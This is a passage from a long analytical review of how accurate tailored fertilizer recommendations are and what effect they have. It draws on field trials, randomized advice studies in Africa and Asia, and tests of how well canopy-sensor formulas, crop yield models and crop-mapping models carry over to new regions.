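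A lower blanket rate of potassium would have achieved most of the Nigerian saving. Potassium had added between zero and 0.4 tonnes of maize on average in the three Nigerian states, so the existing blanket rate was too high almost everywhere. A fair test would compare Nutrient Expert with the best uniform rate that an agronomist could derive from the same 700 omission trials, but Rurinda and colleagues did not include such a rate.

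In Ethiopia, the program's extra nitrogen and potassium did not detectably increase yields, although the potassium was partly meant to keep the soil from being depleted over many years. In Tanzania, drought and fall armyworm, a caterpillar that eats maize, cut yields so badly that the trials there provide little evidence about any of the methods.

### The 31-tool comparison

To judge the accuracy of a nitrogen recommendation, researchers need to know what the best rate was. Ransom and colleagues tested eight nitrogen rates, from 0 to 315 kilograms a hectare (a kilogram a hectare is about 0.9 pounds an acre), at each of 49 sites in eight Corn Belt states between 2014 and 2016. They applied the fertilizer either all at planting or in two parts, with most of it in season. After harvest, they calculated the economically optimal rate for each site and compared it with the rates that publicly available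 tools would have recommended. They evaluated 31 tools, counting a tool twice if it gave a rate for both timings.

The optima covered the whole range from 0 to 315 kilograms. Only 10 of the 31 tools gave rates that rose with the optimum, even at a lenient threshold for statistical significance, and the highest r² (the share of the variation in optima that a tool accounted for) was 0.20. One or two tools would probably have met that threshold by chance, so the ten contain some real information. But when Ransom and colleagues looked at each year separately, six of the ten met it in only one year out of three and one met it in none, which they suspect was due to the weather.

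Most versions of the old yield formula recommended higher rates at the sites that needed less nitrogen. Yet the returns from nearly all the tools were statistically indistinguishable from one another. The table shows selected results for fertilizer applied in two parts. The typical error is the root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large errors.

| Tool | r² | Average error (kg/ha) | Typical error (kg/ha) | Sites within 30 kg of the optimum |
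|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-spring soil nitrate test | 0.20 | −26 | 70 | 37% |
| General in-season soil nitrate test | 0.13 | −4 | 70 | 43% |
| MRTN (36 sites) | not significant | +19 | 72 | 42% |
| Farmer's usual rate | not significant | +31 | 84 | 29% |
| General yield formula | 0.13, wrong direction | +65 | 113 | 18% |
| Maize-N, a crop simulation | not significant | −48 | 122 | 14% |

A tool that is useless for telling fields apart can still be right on average. MRTN gives nearly the same rate to every field in a region, so its rates can have almost no correlation with the optima there, but they were about as close to the optima as those from the best soil tests. The optima for split applications averaged 159 kilograms, with a standard deviation of 70. A farmer who used 159 kilograms at every site would have had a typical error of 70, the same as the two best soil tests. For fertilizer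 applied all at planting, using the average optimum at every site would have given a typical error of 83. No tool that Ransom and colleagues scored on all 49 sites beat the average rate for either timing. Nobody could have known the exact averages in advance, but MRTN came close using earlier trials.

Farmers who followed even the ten successful tools literally would have overreacted. When one of these tools recommended 1 kilogram more, the optimum was on average only 0.31 to 0.84 kilograms higher, depending on the tool. These slopes work like the weight in partial pooling. An adviser could have improved on a tool's raw recommendation by following it part of the way and correcting its average error.

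Moderate errors also cost little because the profit curve is flat near the optimum rate. The general yield formula recommended an average of 65 kilograms a hectare too much nitrogen. At the 88 cents a kilogram that Ransom and colleagues assumed, that excess would waste about $57 a hectare if it added no grain. Shortfalls cost more, which explains why Maize-N was the only tool with clearly lower returns. It recommended far too little nitrogen on average and lost $269 a hectare compared with the optimum rate.

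The other tools' average losses ranged from $50 to $154 a hectare, or about $20 to $62 an acre, which is a wide range to describe as "similar returns". A difference of $42 an acre would matter a great deal to a farmer, but a significance test could easily miss it with such variable sites and so many tools to compare. The result therefore does not show that the choice of tool is unimportant.

An r² of 0.20, however, is worth little money. By the regret formula, a signal of that strength can save at most a fifth of what the best blanket rate loses, or $12 a hectare if that loss were $60. The late-spring test, which had the highest correlation, also requires the farmer to apply fertilizer in season, and a second pass over the field cost $28.40 a hectare at the prices Ransom and colleagues used. The test makes more sense for a farmer who would make that second pass anyway, or whose field has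 had a lot of manure and may need no fertilizer.

The tools differed more in pollution than in profit. Ransom and colleagues estimated the nitrogen lost from each field and valued it at $2.75 a kilogram, based on the cost of preventive measures such as cover crops. Compared with the optimum rate, the tools changed this cost by anywhere from an increase of $185 a hectare to a saving of $54, and yield formulas were among the most expensive. Farmers barely notice the surplus nitrogen, but it may affect people who depend on the water downstream.

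### Adding weather, soil and other tools

Most of these tools use only one or two of the factors that determine how much nitrogen a crop needs. A soil nitrate test, for instance, doesn't account for rain that falls afterwards. The obvious remedy was to add more information.

Bean, Ransom and colleagues (2021), in *Soil hydrologic grouping guide which soil and weather properties best estimate corn nitrogen need*, grouped the 49 sites by how water moves through their soils and built separate models for each group. Organic matter, clay and the evenness of rainfall before the in-season application were generally the most useful predictors. The researchers then tested the models on 165 suitable trials, out of 181 additional ones from six of the same states. Few developers of such tools test them on trials they did not use to build them.

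The models came within 34 kilograms of the optimum at 37% of the new sites for fertilizer applied at planting, and at 42% for fertilizer applied in season. The typical errors were 70 and 68 kilograms. MRTN came within a slightly narrower range of the optimum at 39% and 42% of the original sites. The comparison is rough because the sites differ, but it shows no sign of a large improvement. The models did better than the states' own recommendations where the crop needed less than 100 kilograms. Where it needed more than 150, their rates were too low, which costs a farmer more than applying too much.

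Combining tools looks more promising. In *Combining corn N recommendation tools for an improved economical optimal nitrogen rate estimation*, Ransom, Kitchen and colleagues (2023) reasoned that tools measuring different things may correct one another. For fertilizer applied at planting, they fed the rates from a yield formula, a soil nitrate test and Maize-N into a regression that shrinks its coefficients to limit overfitting. The combination had an r² of 0.46, compared with 0.19 for the best of the three alone. Maize-N could contribute despite doing so badly by itself because a regression can correct a tool whose rates are consistently too low, provided they still vary with the need for nitrogen.

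By the regret formula, an r² of 0.46 could save nearly half of a blanket rate's loss. But that r² comes from the same 49 trials and is the best of many combinations, so part of it may be luck. Ransom and colleagues also found that, after allowing for the cost of using several tools, combining them sometimes raised profit and otherwise left it about the same. In a more recent analysis, apparently of the same trials, Arya and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all of their procedure's yield advantage vanished when they scored it on plots they had held back, which is a reason for caution about these results.

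### How far a soil test can miss

Measurement error may be part of the problem. Schut and Giller (2020), in *Soil-based, field-specific fertilizer recommendations are a pipe-dream*, examined how much sampling and laboratory errors affect the recommended rate. They considered a single *composite sample*, a mix of soil from several spots in a field. The result depends on which spots the sampler chose. The same laboratory may also report different values for the same soil, and two laboratories may differ even more.

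Schut and Giller calculated 90% intervals for the recommendation, using what they regard as conservative estimates of these errors. The intervals were 86 to 186 kilograms per hectare for nitrogen, 0 to 58 for phosphorus, and 38 to 114 for potassium. A farmer who sent in a second sample from an unchanged field could therefore be advised to use twice as much nitrogen.

Whether an interval is too wide depends on how much fields differ. The phosphorus interval covers the whole range, 0 to 50 kilograms, that Ethiopian researchers recommended for their varied soils in the 1980s. With an error that large, one sample could hardly distinguish the country's richest soils from its poorest, so "pipe-dream" seems a fair description for phosphorus.

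Measurement error seems to explain less of the inaccuracy in nitrogen recommendations. If the errors are roughly normal, an interval of 100 kilograms implies a standard error of about 30. The optimal doses in the Corn Belt trials had a standard deviation of 70 to 83 kilograms. If measurement were the only source of error, a soil test there would account for more than 80% of the variation in optimal doses, but the best one accounted for 20%. The comparison is loose, because the error estimates and the optimal doses come from different settings. It suggests, though, that most of the nitrogen error arises after the soil is sampled, from the season's weather and from the formula that turns a test result into a dose, so better laboratories would not remove it.

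Taking more soil samples can reduce the error that comes from the choice of sampling spots. Averaging four independent samples halves this error compared with taking one, but it does not correct for a laboratory that consistently reads high. An extra sample is worth taking only if the loss it is expected to prevent exceeds its price. Science Societies' *Understanding fertilizer recommendation foundations* (2026) describes composite samples from fairly uniform areas as common practice in the United States, with denser grid or zone sampling for site-specific management.

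In Tigray, northern Ethiopia, by contrast, phosphorus rates based on soil tests produced 26% more grain than the blanket recommendation, according to Erkossa and colleagues. Local calibration may have made the soil test more useful than most. But if the tested plots also received a different amount of phosphorus on average, some of the gain came from a better average dose, which farmers could have applied without testing each field.

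On small African farms, asking farmers may be a cheaper way to get information than testing the soil. *Is soil analysis data of real value for smallholder farmers?*, a conference abstract from Wageningen University, argues that soil analysis there is expensive and uncertain, and at best confirms what farmers already know, such as that manured fields are much better than unmanured ones. The Nigerian trials fit this view. Recommendations from a program that relied on questions to farmers and advisers earned almost as much there as those based on laboratory tests, even before subtracting the cost of the tests.

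## What happens when farmers are given tailored advice?

Tailored advice alone often changes little on the farm. Where it has raised yields, much of the gain may have come from something other than the tailoring. In most field trials of the advice's accuracy, researchers decided how much fertilizer went on each plot. Economists have run trials in which they randomly chose who received advice, then let the farmers decide how much fertilizer to use. The average results of these trials include farmers who ignored the advice, so they measure the effect of giving advice, including how farmers respond to it.

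### Malawi: farmers took the money and left the advice

For two decades Malawi's government has sold selected farmers a subsidized package of one 50-kilogram bag of urea, a nitrogen fertilizer, and one of NPK, a blend of nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium. The package is the same for every soil. *Soil tests, vouchers, and the limits of site-specific fertilizer recommendations* (Assefa, Atkinson and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of an alternative with 2,034 households in 113 villages. The researchers randomly assigned each village to one of three groups. One group received a soil-test recommendation for a plot of the farmer's choice before planting in 2024. Another received the same recommendation and a voucher for 170,000 kwacha, about $100, which matched the value of the subsidy. Farmers could spend the voucher on any fertilizer at the nearest shop of one chain. The control group got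 its soil-test results only after the harvest.

In the advice-only group, 97% of households remembered receiving the advice, 81% of those found it easy to understand, and 61% said they had followed it. Yet the group's fertilizer use, yields and profits did not measurably differ from the control group's.

The voucher group used 29 kilograms more fertilizer on their maize plots than the control group's 83, and harvested 151 kilograms more maize, a gain of 19%. Yield per acre rose by 44%, but voucher plots were smaller on average, so Assefa and colleagues consider 19% the more cautious figure. (Their abstract gives "roughly one-third", which matches neither.)

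The extra fertilizer was almost entirely urea and NPK in equal parts, as in the government package. The soil-test recommendations seldom included urea. They included a potassium fertilizer for 910 of about 1,160 households, but nobody with a voucher applied it. Urea typically made up half of the combined urea and NPK on a plot, whether or not the farmer's recommendation listed it. In the voucher group, 93% said they had followed the recommendation, but fewer than 2% had applied exactly the recommended products, even ignoring amounts. An agency that judged the programme by asking farmers whether they followed the advice would have considered it a great success.

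Voucher farmers' profits on maize rose by about 190,000 kwacha, to about 50% above the control group's. Around half of the increase was money they no longer had to spend on fertilizer. At the median farm price, the additional maize was worth about 113,000 kwacha, which was less than the cost of the voucher, even before adding the cost of the soil test. At retail prices in the following months, the maize would have been worth more than the voucher cost, and those prices are a fair way to value it for households that buy maize.

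No group received a voucher without advice, so the trial cannot show whether the advice contributed to the 19% gain, though the purchases suggest it contributed little. Assefa and colleagues call the gain a lower bound on what farmers could achieve by following the recommendations in full. This assumes the recommendations were right, but hardly anyone applied the potassium and nobody applied the lime, so the trial provides no evidence for or against that assumption.

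### Ethiopia: a gain from advice alone

*Site-specific agronomic information and technology adoption* (Ayalew, Chamberlin and Newman, 2022) tested tailored fertilizer advice with 738 households in Ethiopia's main maize areas. In 2018, one group received advice on which fertilizer to use on a particular plot, how much to apply and when, and what yield to expect. A second group received the same advice with free crop insurance, and a control group received nothing new. In the advice-only group, fertilizer use rose by 15 to 17%, yields by 14% (458 kilograms a hectare), and profit after fertilizer costs by 14%.

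Ayalew and colleagues put more weight on another result, that the advice narrowed the gap between actual and recommended nutrient use by about 18 kilograms a hectare. This is a poor measure because they compared treated farmers' use with site-specific rates and control farmers' use with regional rates. If the site-specific rates were closer to what farmers already used, the gap would shrink even if no one changed how much they applied.

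The yields are more reliable evidence because the same measure was used for every group, but they are also puzzling. Insured farmers gained just as much maize even though their fertilizer use did not measurably rise. Better timing and a better spread of fertilizer among farms may each explain part of the gain. In the advice-only group, fertilizer use rose by about a fifth at the low end of the range and fell by about a fifth at the very top.

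The contrast with Malawi is also less clear than it looks. The estimated effect of advice alone in Malawi is a 4% rise in fertilizer on maize plots, with a 95% confidence interval from a 12% fall to a 20% rise. The Ethiopian increase is well within that range, and would narrowly miss significance at the 5% level. The Malawian range also includes the Ethiopian gain for total harvest, but not for yield per acre. The evidence that Malawian farmers did not switch products is much stronger.

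### Tanzania: advice and money together

Aurélie Harou and colleagues ran a trial around Morogoro in Tanzania that included the voucher-only group missing in Malawi. UC Davis' *Increasing Maize Yields with Soil Testing and Subsidies in Tanzania* reports that 740 farmers in 47 villages received a soil-test recommendation, a voucher, both or neither. The voucher covered fertilizer for half an acre, and farmers could exchange it for other farm supplies or cash. Before the trial, fewer than 1% of the farmers used fertilizer.

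Of the farmers given both advice and a voucher, 92% bought fertilizer, compared with 31% of those given only a voucher. The advice also changed which fertilizer they bought. Assefa and colleagues report that 50% of farmers with both used ammonium sulphate, which supplies sulphur as well as nitrogen, compared with 4% of those with only a voucher. Drought then cut yields by about 30% in every group except the one that received both. Neither the advice nor the voucher alone had a detectable effect on yield.

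UC Davis estimates that a farmer who paid for the soil test and the recommended fertilizer would still earn 103,000 shillings ($44) more on one acre. A UC Davis news article from the same project, *Tanzania Field Trial Finds On-site Soil Testing and Subsidies Can Increase Fertilizer*, puts the gain at 37,000 shillings ($16), and neither account explains the difference.

Based on soil tests, 95% of the farmers were advised to apply ammonium sulphate. Official advice for the region left out sulphur, so the tailored advice mainly corrected an omission that affected nearly everyone. The government could have corrected it by changing the blanket recommendation. This is good evidence for testing a sample of a region's soils before advising its farmers, but much weaker evidence for testing every field.

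### Nigeria: a control group with blanket advice

*Digital extension, price risk, and farm performance* (Oyinbo, Chamberlin and colleagues, 2021) and *Sustainable maize intensification through site-specific nutrient management advice* (Maertens, Oyinbo and colleagues, 2023) both analyse a trial in northern Nigeria that came closer to comparing tailored with blanket advice. The trial followed 792 households in 99 villages over three harvests. Control farmers received the standard recommendation, which includes 120 kilograms of nitrogen a hectare. A second group received rates from Nutrient Expert, the program that had matched blanket advice on yield in field trials. A third group also received Nutrient Expert rates, and was shown how maize prices had varied over nine years and how such variation would affect the return on fertilizer.

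In the study by Maertens and colleagues, tailored advice had raised yields by 8 or 9% after two years, though this result did not hold in all of their statistical checks. When farmers also received price information, yields rose by about 18% and net revenue rose by 14%, or $69 a hectare. Without the price information, net revenue did not clearly change.

The tailoring probably explains little of this. The program's nitrogen rates averaged 129 to 135 kilograms, close to the blanket 120, while farmers were applying about 60. A farmer applying 60 kilograms would need to apply much more whether the advice was 110 or 150. Only the group given price information applied more, by about 16 kilograms of all nutrients combined. Oyinbo and colleagues found that after two years only households in the wealthier half had increased their use.

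Unlike the control group, both treated groups also received general advice to split the nitrogen into several applications, apply some fertilizer at sowing, place it beside each plant, and combine it with manure. At the start, about 30% of farmers followed at least three of these practices. Tailored advice raised that share by 22 percentage points after two years, and by 34 points when combined with the price information. Maertens and colleagues think these practices explain more of the gains than extra fertilizer does, and acknowledge that the practices are the same for every field. The price history was also the same for the whole region.

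They estimate that developing such a program for a new region costs a million dollars or more. That is cheap when spread over several million farmers, but a small region might do better to spend the money on teaching the general practices.

### What the trials have in common

The evidence from Bangladesh is also discouraging. Assefa and colleagues report that Beg, Islam and Rahman (2024) found little sign that recommending plot-specific fertilizer quantities affected what farmers used or harvested. The table compares each treatment with the control group, using two-year results for Nigeria.

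| Trial | What farmers received | Fertilizer | Maize yield | Farmer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi | Advice | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Malawi | Advice and voucher | +34% | +19% | +50% |
| Ethiopia | Advice | +15 to 17% | +14% | +14% |
| Ethiopia | Advice and insurance | No clear change | +15% | +13% |
| Tanzania | Advice or voucher alone | 31% bought some with the voucher | No clear change | – |
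| Tanzania | Advice and voucher | 92% bought some | Avoided a 30% drought loss | +$16 or $44 an acre (estimates) |
| Nigeria | Advice | No clear change | +8 to 9% | No clear change |
| Nigeria | Advice and price history | +15% | +18% | +14% |
| Bangladesh | Advice | Little change | Little change (crop yield) | – |

In the Malawi, Ethiopia and Tanzania studies, no group received fresh blanket advice, so the results cannot separate the effect of a tailored rate from the effect of a visit by an adviser with a specific number. Ayalew and colleagues tried to separate them afterwards by looking at the farmers who already knew the regional recommendation, about 65% of their sample. The gap closed at least as much among these farmers, but this check relies on the same flawed measure of the gap. The Nigeria study had the right control group, but its treated farmers received too much besides the tailored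 rate to isolate its effect. A clean test would send every farmer the same adviser, with the same information on timing and prices, and vary only whether the rate came from the region's trials or from the farmer's own field.

### Why farmers in some places acted on the advice

Whether farmers follow tailored advice depends a good deal on money. The Tanzanian farmers needed a voucher before they acted, and in Nigeria poorer households did not buy more fertilizer. Farmers seem to find advice easier to follow when it requires labour instead of cash. In an earlier trial in central Malawi (Nyondo and colleagues, 2025), soil-test advice led farmers to make more compost and plant on time but not to buy more fertilizer.

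Even the Malawian voucher was often too small. Only 14% of those who redeemed it said it covered the full recommended purchase. The rest had to choose among the products, and the recommendation did not rank them by priority. Assefa and colleagues suggest that future advice should, which seems sensible because the best plan for a farmer with $100 may not be a smaller version of the best plan for one with $200.

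Even perfect tailored advice adds nothing for a farmer who can't afford to follow the blanket advice. In the example field from the American Corn Belt, the best rate is 180 pounds of nitrogen an acre. A farmer who follows blanket advice of 140 pounds loses $20 an acre compared with the best rate, so perfect tailored advice is worth $20 an acre to that farmer. A farmer who can afford only 60 pounds will apply 60 under either recommendation and lose $180 an acre compared with the best rate.

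The Malawians may have bought urea and NPK because the shops had nothing else. Money does not explain their choice. In Tanzania, the researchers persuaded dealers to bring every recommended product to each village by guaranteeing them a minimum level of sales. Assefa and colleagues had no records of what the Malawian shops stocked. Some control farmers used potassium fertilizer and calcium ammonium nitrate, a substitute for urea, so both were on sale somewhere. Voucher farmers, who had to spend their vouchers at one particular shop, used less calcium ammonium nitrate and no potassium fertilizer. Either limited stock at those shops or a preference for familiar fertilizers could explain this difference.

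Habit is the other likely reason. Nearly all the Ethiopian farmers already used fertilizer, and following the advice mostly meant adjusting the amount of products they knew. In Malawi, it meant buying something different from the one package farmers had known for twenty years. Ammonium sulphate was new to the Tanzanians as well, but they had hardly any fertilizer habits to change. Since Tanzania differed from Malawi in both supply and habit, the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. Assefa and colleagues propose a trial that could do so by stocking the unfamiliar products in randomly chosen shops.

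Difficulty in reading the advice was probably a minor obstacle in Malawi, where the report used colour-coded bars and most farmers found it easy to read. It has mattered more in India, where the government's soil health cards were hard to interpret. Simpler advice can help. In Bangladesh, where written advice on quantities had achieved little, Islam and Beg (2021) gave farmers a few rules of thumb and a chart for judging the colour of rice leaves. Urea use fell by 8% with no loss of yield. The chart is also a kind of site-specific advice, because farmers compare it with the crop in their own fields.

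Trust is the explanation with the least evidence. Oyinbo and colleagues cite an Indian trial in which soil health cards did not change fertilizer use, mainly because farmers did not trust the recommendations. They suggest that disclosing uncertain returns may make advice more credible, which would fit the Nigerian results. In Malawi, the agents who gave the advice worked for a fertilizer company, which might have made farmers wary, but the trial did not measure this.

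A policy's value at a site therefore depends on the soil, what people there can buy, what they can afford and what they are willing to try. Two districts with identical soils and yield response curves can get quite different results from the same recommendation if only one has a dealer who sells the product. This difference would look like a response shift to a developer who records only soil tests, advice and harvests, and more soil data would not explain it.

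### Why the tools rarely spread

Few of these programs reach many farmers once a pilot project ends. Sida, Gameda and colleagues (2023), in *Failure to scale in digital agronomy*, reviewed 442 comparisons of seven kinds of site-specific tools with farmers' own practice. The tools raised yields by more than 5% in 75% of the comparisons. The researchers also surveyed people who develop or study such tools and received 81 replies, a response rate of about 20%. About 65% of respondents said their tool reached less than 5% of the intended farmers, or that its reach was unknown. The highest reach reported was 20 to 30%. More than 70% of respondents said that neither the national advisory service nor private business had adopted the tool. Developers have little reason to understate their success, so actual reach may be lower.

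Respondents who blamed technical problems, such as complicated software or heavy demands for data, tended to report reaching a smaller share of farmers. Sida and colleagues describe this as a 177% fall in the probability of reaching more than a tenth of farmers, but a probability cannot fall by more than 100%. Their coefficient means that the odds of reaching more than a tenth, rather than fewer than 5%, were about 83% lower. Even the corrected figure is only a rough indication, because the survey had so few replies and included no farmers or advisory officials.

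Advisers' workload is a more concrete obstacle to tailored advice. Usually only advisers have access to the tools, and each of them already serves a great many farmers. Tailored advice requires them to visit farms, which a blanket recommendation does not, and one farm may need separate advice for several fields.

Sida and colleagues also argue that the farmers who could gain most are the least able to act on the advice. The tools raised yields proportionally more where existing yields were low, and farmers with low yields tend to have little money for inputs. Chance probably exaggerates the larger gains on low-yield farms, as it did the gains on the poorest farms in the Kenyan paired trials. The claim that these farmers lack money for inputs has better support, because the Nigerian trial produced the same finding in a different way.

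The tools adjust to differences in soil and crops, but hardly at all to differences between their users. None of the tools reviewed could use its earlier advice when making the next recommendation. Unless an adviser steps in, such a tool can recommend the same fertilizer every year to a farmer who cannot afford or obtain it.

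## How much accuracy do models lose in a new region?

Some models lose almost no accuracy in a new region, while others become useless. Moving a yield model for American corn to another farm region raised its typical error by about half. A crop-mapping model classified 65% of the land correctly in the United States but 40% in Europe. Few studies measure how much worse the advice gets, although that matters more to farmers than errors in predicted yield.

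### Canopy sensors outside their home states

A canopy sensor shines light on a growing crop and measures how much the leaves reflect. Corn that lacks nitrogen reflects more red light than healthy corn, and smaller plants reflect less near-infrared light, so the ratio of red to near-infrared rises as the shortage gets worse. To use the University of Missouri's formula, a farmer gives one strip of the field plenty of nitrogen at planting and compares the rest of the crop with it in early summer:

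nitrogen rate (kg/ha) = 280 × (ratio in the crop ÷ ratio in the strip) − 224.

The formula recommends 56 kilograms if the two ratios are equal and 126 if the crop's ratio is 25% higher. Comparing the crop with a strip in the same field should cancel much of the effect of local soil and weather on the reading, but the formula's constants, 280 and 224, come from work in Missouri.

In *Active-Optical Reflectance Sensing Corn Algorithms Evaluated over the United States Midwest* (2018), Bean, Kitchen and colleagues tested this formula and two others at the same 49 Corn Belt sites used to compare 31 nitrogen tools. Every version of each formula missed the economic optimum by more than 34 kilograms a hectare at half or more of the sites. The table gives results for corn that had received 45 kilograms of nitrogen a hectare at planting.

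| Formula | Sites within 34 kg of the optimum | Typical error (kg/ha) | Median error (kg/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri | 29% | 74 | −43 |
| Holland-Schepers | 16% | 103 | −88 |
| Oklahoma State | 14% | 118 | −96 |

Applying the average optimum at every site gave a typical error of 70 kilograms, and even the Missouri formula did slightly worse. For each extra kilogram that a site needed, the formula recommended only 0.13 kilograms more. The test may understate what an experienced user could achieve with the Holland-Schepers formula, because it left out an adjustment for the farmer's knowledge of the field.

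The Missouri formula had looked profitable in its home state, where sensor-based rates earned $42 a hectare more than farmers' usual rates in 55 on-farm trials. But profit is a different measure from distance to the optimum, and Bean and colleagues don't separately report how accurate each formula was in its home state. Some of the error may therefore not come from using the formulas in a new region.

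The Oklahoma formula gives clearer evidence of a response shift. It estimates a field's yield without more nitrogen and how many times larger the yield would be with enough of it. It then recommends 0.025 kilograms of nitrogen for each extra kilogram of grain. On average, it estimated the yield without more nitrogen at 6,100 kilograms a hectare and the multiplier at 1.2, when the true averages were 7,510 and 2.0. The estimated averages give 6,100 × 0.2 × 0.025, or about 31 kilograms of nitrogen a hectare. The true averages give 188, much closer to the average optimum of 159. The final calculation was sound, but the equations that estimated its inputs came from hot, dry Oklahoma, where the same sensor reading corresponded to a different yield. The developers had warned users that these equations needed local data.

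Equipment can also differ between sites. The Missouri formula's developers used an older sensor than the one in the eight-state test, so Bean and colleagues converted the new readings to what the older sensor would have shown. But the formula came within 34 kilograms at fewer sites with converted readings (29%) than with raw ones (37%). Bean and colleagues could not explain the difference, which amounted to four sites.

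Changing the colour of light had larger effects. Replacing red with "red edge", a slightly longer wavelength, raised the Holland-Schepers formula's success rate from 16% to 29%. In the Oklahoma formula, the same substitution cut the estimated unfertilized yield from 6,100 to 552 kilograms and the recommended nitrogen to less than 25 kilograms. Both kinds of light produce an index between 0 and 1, so a program that checks only for impossible values would accept an index calculated from the wrong light.

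### Yield models in new regions and countries

Recent yield models use far more data than a canopy sensor, but they also lose accuracy in new places. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Climate-Aware Crop Yield Prediction with Earth Observation Data*, Chakravarty (2025) tested two of them on about 1,200 American counties, divided into seven farm regions. One combines several years of weather with information from neighbouring counties, and the other combines weather with satellite images. Chakravarty trained each model in one region and tested it on the 2022 harvest there and in the other six.

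Averaged over all pairs of regions, the weather-and-neighbours model's typical error for corn rose from 28 bushels an acre in the region where it was trained to 42 in a new region. For soybeans, it rose from 7.4 to 12.7. Errors varied widely between pairs. A version trained in the Eastern Uplands predicted corn yields in the Northern Crescent with an error of 22 bushels an acre, slightly lower than the local version's 24, but its error in the Prairie Gateway was 97.

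The Prairie Gateway was the hardest region to predict. Corn models trained in other regions missed by 67 bushels on average, and even the local model missed by 43, so moving to a new region accounts for only part of the error. Chakravarty points to the dry climate, sparse yield records and irrigation, which the models did not include. If two counties have the same weather but only one irrigates, a model based only on weather predicts the same yield for both.

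In three further tests, Chakravarty trained the models on three regions and tested them in a fourth. The weather-and-neighbours model's corn error was 3%, 22% and 48% higher than a local model's. The satellite model's was 19%, 5% and 15% higher, which Chakravarty describes as more stable. But the satellite model had less accuracy to lose, because it already predicted poorly in its home region. Its actual errors were larger in all three tests, and in the hardest one it missed by 50 bushels, compared with 32 for the weather-and-neighbours model.

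Adjei (2026), in *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?*, tested models on 6,404 records of maize yield from small farms in Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, Rwanda and Tanzania. The models used satellite images, and some also used rainfall. Their R² was 0.17 to 0.30 when Adjei mixed the countries and held out a random fifth of the records at a time, but fell to between −0.09 and −0.03 when he held out a whole country. A negative R² means that the model was less accurate than predicting the test fields' average yield for every field.

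Adjei calls the first set of results "within-country" accuracy, but the models may have learned little about the differences between fields within a country. Average yields ranged from 1.3 tonnes a hectare in Nigeria to 4.0 in Rwanda. Calculated from his summary figures, using only the five national averages as predictions would give an R² of about 0.27, nearly as high as the best model's 0.30. A model tested on a random split can therefore get most of its R² by identifying the country, which it cannot do when that country is missing from the training data.

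The results support Adjei's view that the main obstacle to predicting yields in a new country is the difference in yield levels between countries. Nigeria and Rwanda, the countries with the lowest and highest yields, were the hardest to predict. The typical error in a held-out country was about 1.85 tonnes a hectare at best. Predicting that country's actual average yield for every field would reduce the error to about 1.56 tonnes, so a modest yield survey might improve the predictions more than better images would. The Nigerian result is less reliable than the others because Nigeria's yields are averages for administrative areas, but leaving Nigeria out did not make the R² positive.

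### What pretraining fixed

Developers hoped that *pretraining* would make models less dependent on local data. A pretrained model first learns general patterns from a huge archive of unlabelled images, then needs fewer labelled examples for each task. Adjei tried this with the first version of Prithvi, a satellite-image model from NASA and IBM. Its best R² in held-out countries was −0.03, compared with −0.07 for ordinary satellite measurements, and this gap was much smaller than the differences between countries. The test was hard for Prithvi because it had learned from sequences of images through the season, but Adjei gave it one composite image per field and did not train it further on African farms.

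In *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*, Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested a newer and larger version of Prithvi. Its developers had trained it to map crops using about 5,000 labelled American images. The model takes three images of each place from different dates and assigns every patch of land to one of 13 classes, such as corn, forest or open water. The researchers ran it unchanged on 37 large areas in North America, South America and Europe and compared its maps with official or regional ones.

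| Region | Areas tested | Land classified correctly | Class-balanced score (0 to 1) | Gain in accuracy over the first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12 | 65% | 0.34 | 5.5 points |
| South America | 7 | 55% | 0.19 | 6.8 points |
| Canada | 9 | 46% | 0.16 | 4.1 points |
| Europe | 9 | 40% | 0.25 | 10.5 points |

The newer version helped most in Europe, where the first had classified only about 30% of the land correctly. So larger-scale pretraining reduced the accuracy loss but did not eliminate it. The worst results came from Ravenna in Italy (24%), and from Oise in France and La Campana in Spain (both 28%). The model also did badly in parts of its home country. Its accuracy was 46% around Dimmitt, Texas, compared with 84% around Kearney, Nebraska.

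The model did worse in Canada than in Europe on the class-balanced score, which gives a rare crop as much weight as a common land type. A few types of land cover dominate the Canadian areas, so the model could get much of the map right while missing most of the minor crops. Some errors also arose because the American classes did not suit other places. When Kolluru and colleagues merged the classes that the model most often confused, such as forest with wetlands and alfalfa with fallow land, accuracy rose by 19 points in Canada and by 2 in the United States. Merging classes can never lower accuracy, so some of this gain reflects an easier test, but the class-balanced score rose as well.

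The timing of the images mattered as much as the place. At eight sites, Kolluru and colleagues compared images from the growing season with images from outside it. Around Urbana, Illinois, accuracy fell from 76% in the growing season to 10% outside it, while the model's average confidence fell only from 78% to 57%. Scores for crops fell by more than 80%, because the model distinguishes crops by how they change through the season. Scores for water, natural vegetation and built-up land fell much less.

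Images that don't match the local growing season can clearly ruin a map, but they probably do not explain most of the accuracy gap between the United States and Europe. Kolluru and colleagues conclude that such images cause much of the decline between continents, which their results do not establish. The European images came from spring, summer and autumn, much like the American ones. At the two European sites in the timing experiment, accuracy was only 43% and 56% even with images from the right season.

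### Why accurate yields can lead to the wrong rate

None of these models can recommend a fertilizer rate, because none of them takes the rate as an input. Even when a model does, accurate yield predictions do not guarantee good advice, as the eight-state corn trials showed. The best rate depends on how much yield each extra unit of fertilizer adds, not on the total yield, so a model that is off by a tonne on every farm in a new country could still give perfect advice there.

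Wang and Yang (2026), in *Accurate prediction is not profitable advice*, use a wheat yield curve from Broadbalk, a long-running English fertilizer experiment, to illustrate how a more accurate yield prediction can lead to worse advice. A prediction that was 1.5 tonnes a hectare off everywhere still led to exactly the right fertilizer rate. Another was typically only 0.24 tonnes off, but its curve bent too gently and led to a rate 50 kilograms too high, which cost the equivalent of 0.11 tonnes of grain.

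They then trained six kinds of model on 402 Broadbalk curves and scored the models' advice by lost profit in years held out of training. The models that predicted yield most accurately did not give the most profitable advice, and the rank correlation between yield accuracy and profitability was only 0.09. At normal prices, every model did worse than RB209, the standard British fertilizer guide. Some did better than RB209 when nitrogen was very expensive, because the guide does not adjust for prices.

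Wang and Yang also applied one of these models, without retraining, to 490 curves from Woburn, another English experiment, on lighter soil. The median loss at Woburn was 0.074 tonnes of grain a hectare, compared with 0.080 at Broadbalk. By this measure the advice was no worse at the new site, but the comparison is rough because losses would also be smaller if the profit curve were flatter at Woburn.

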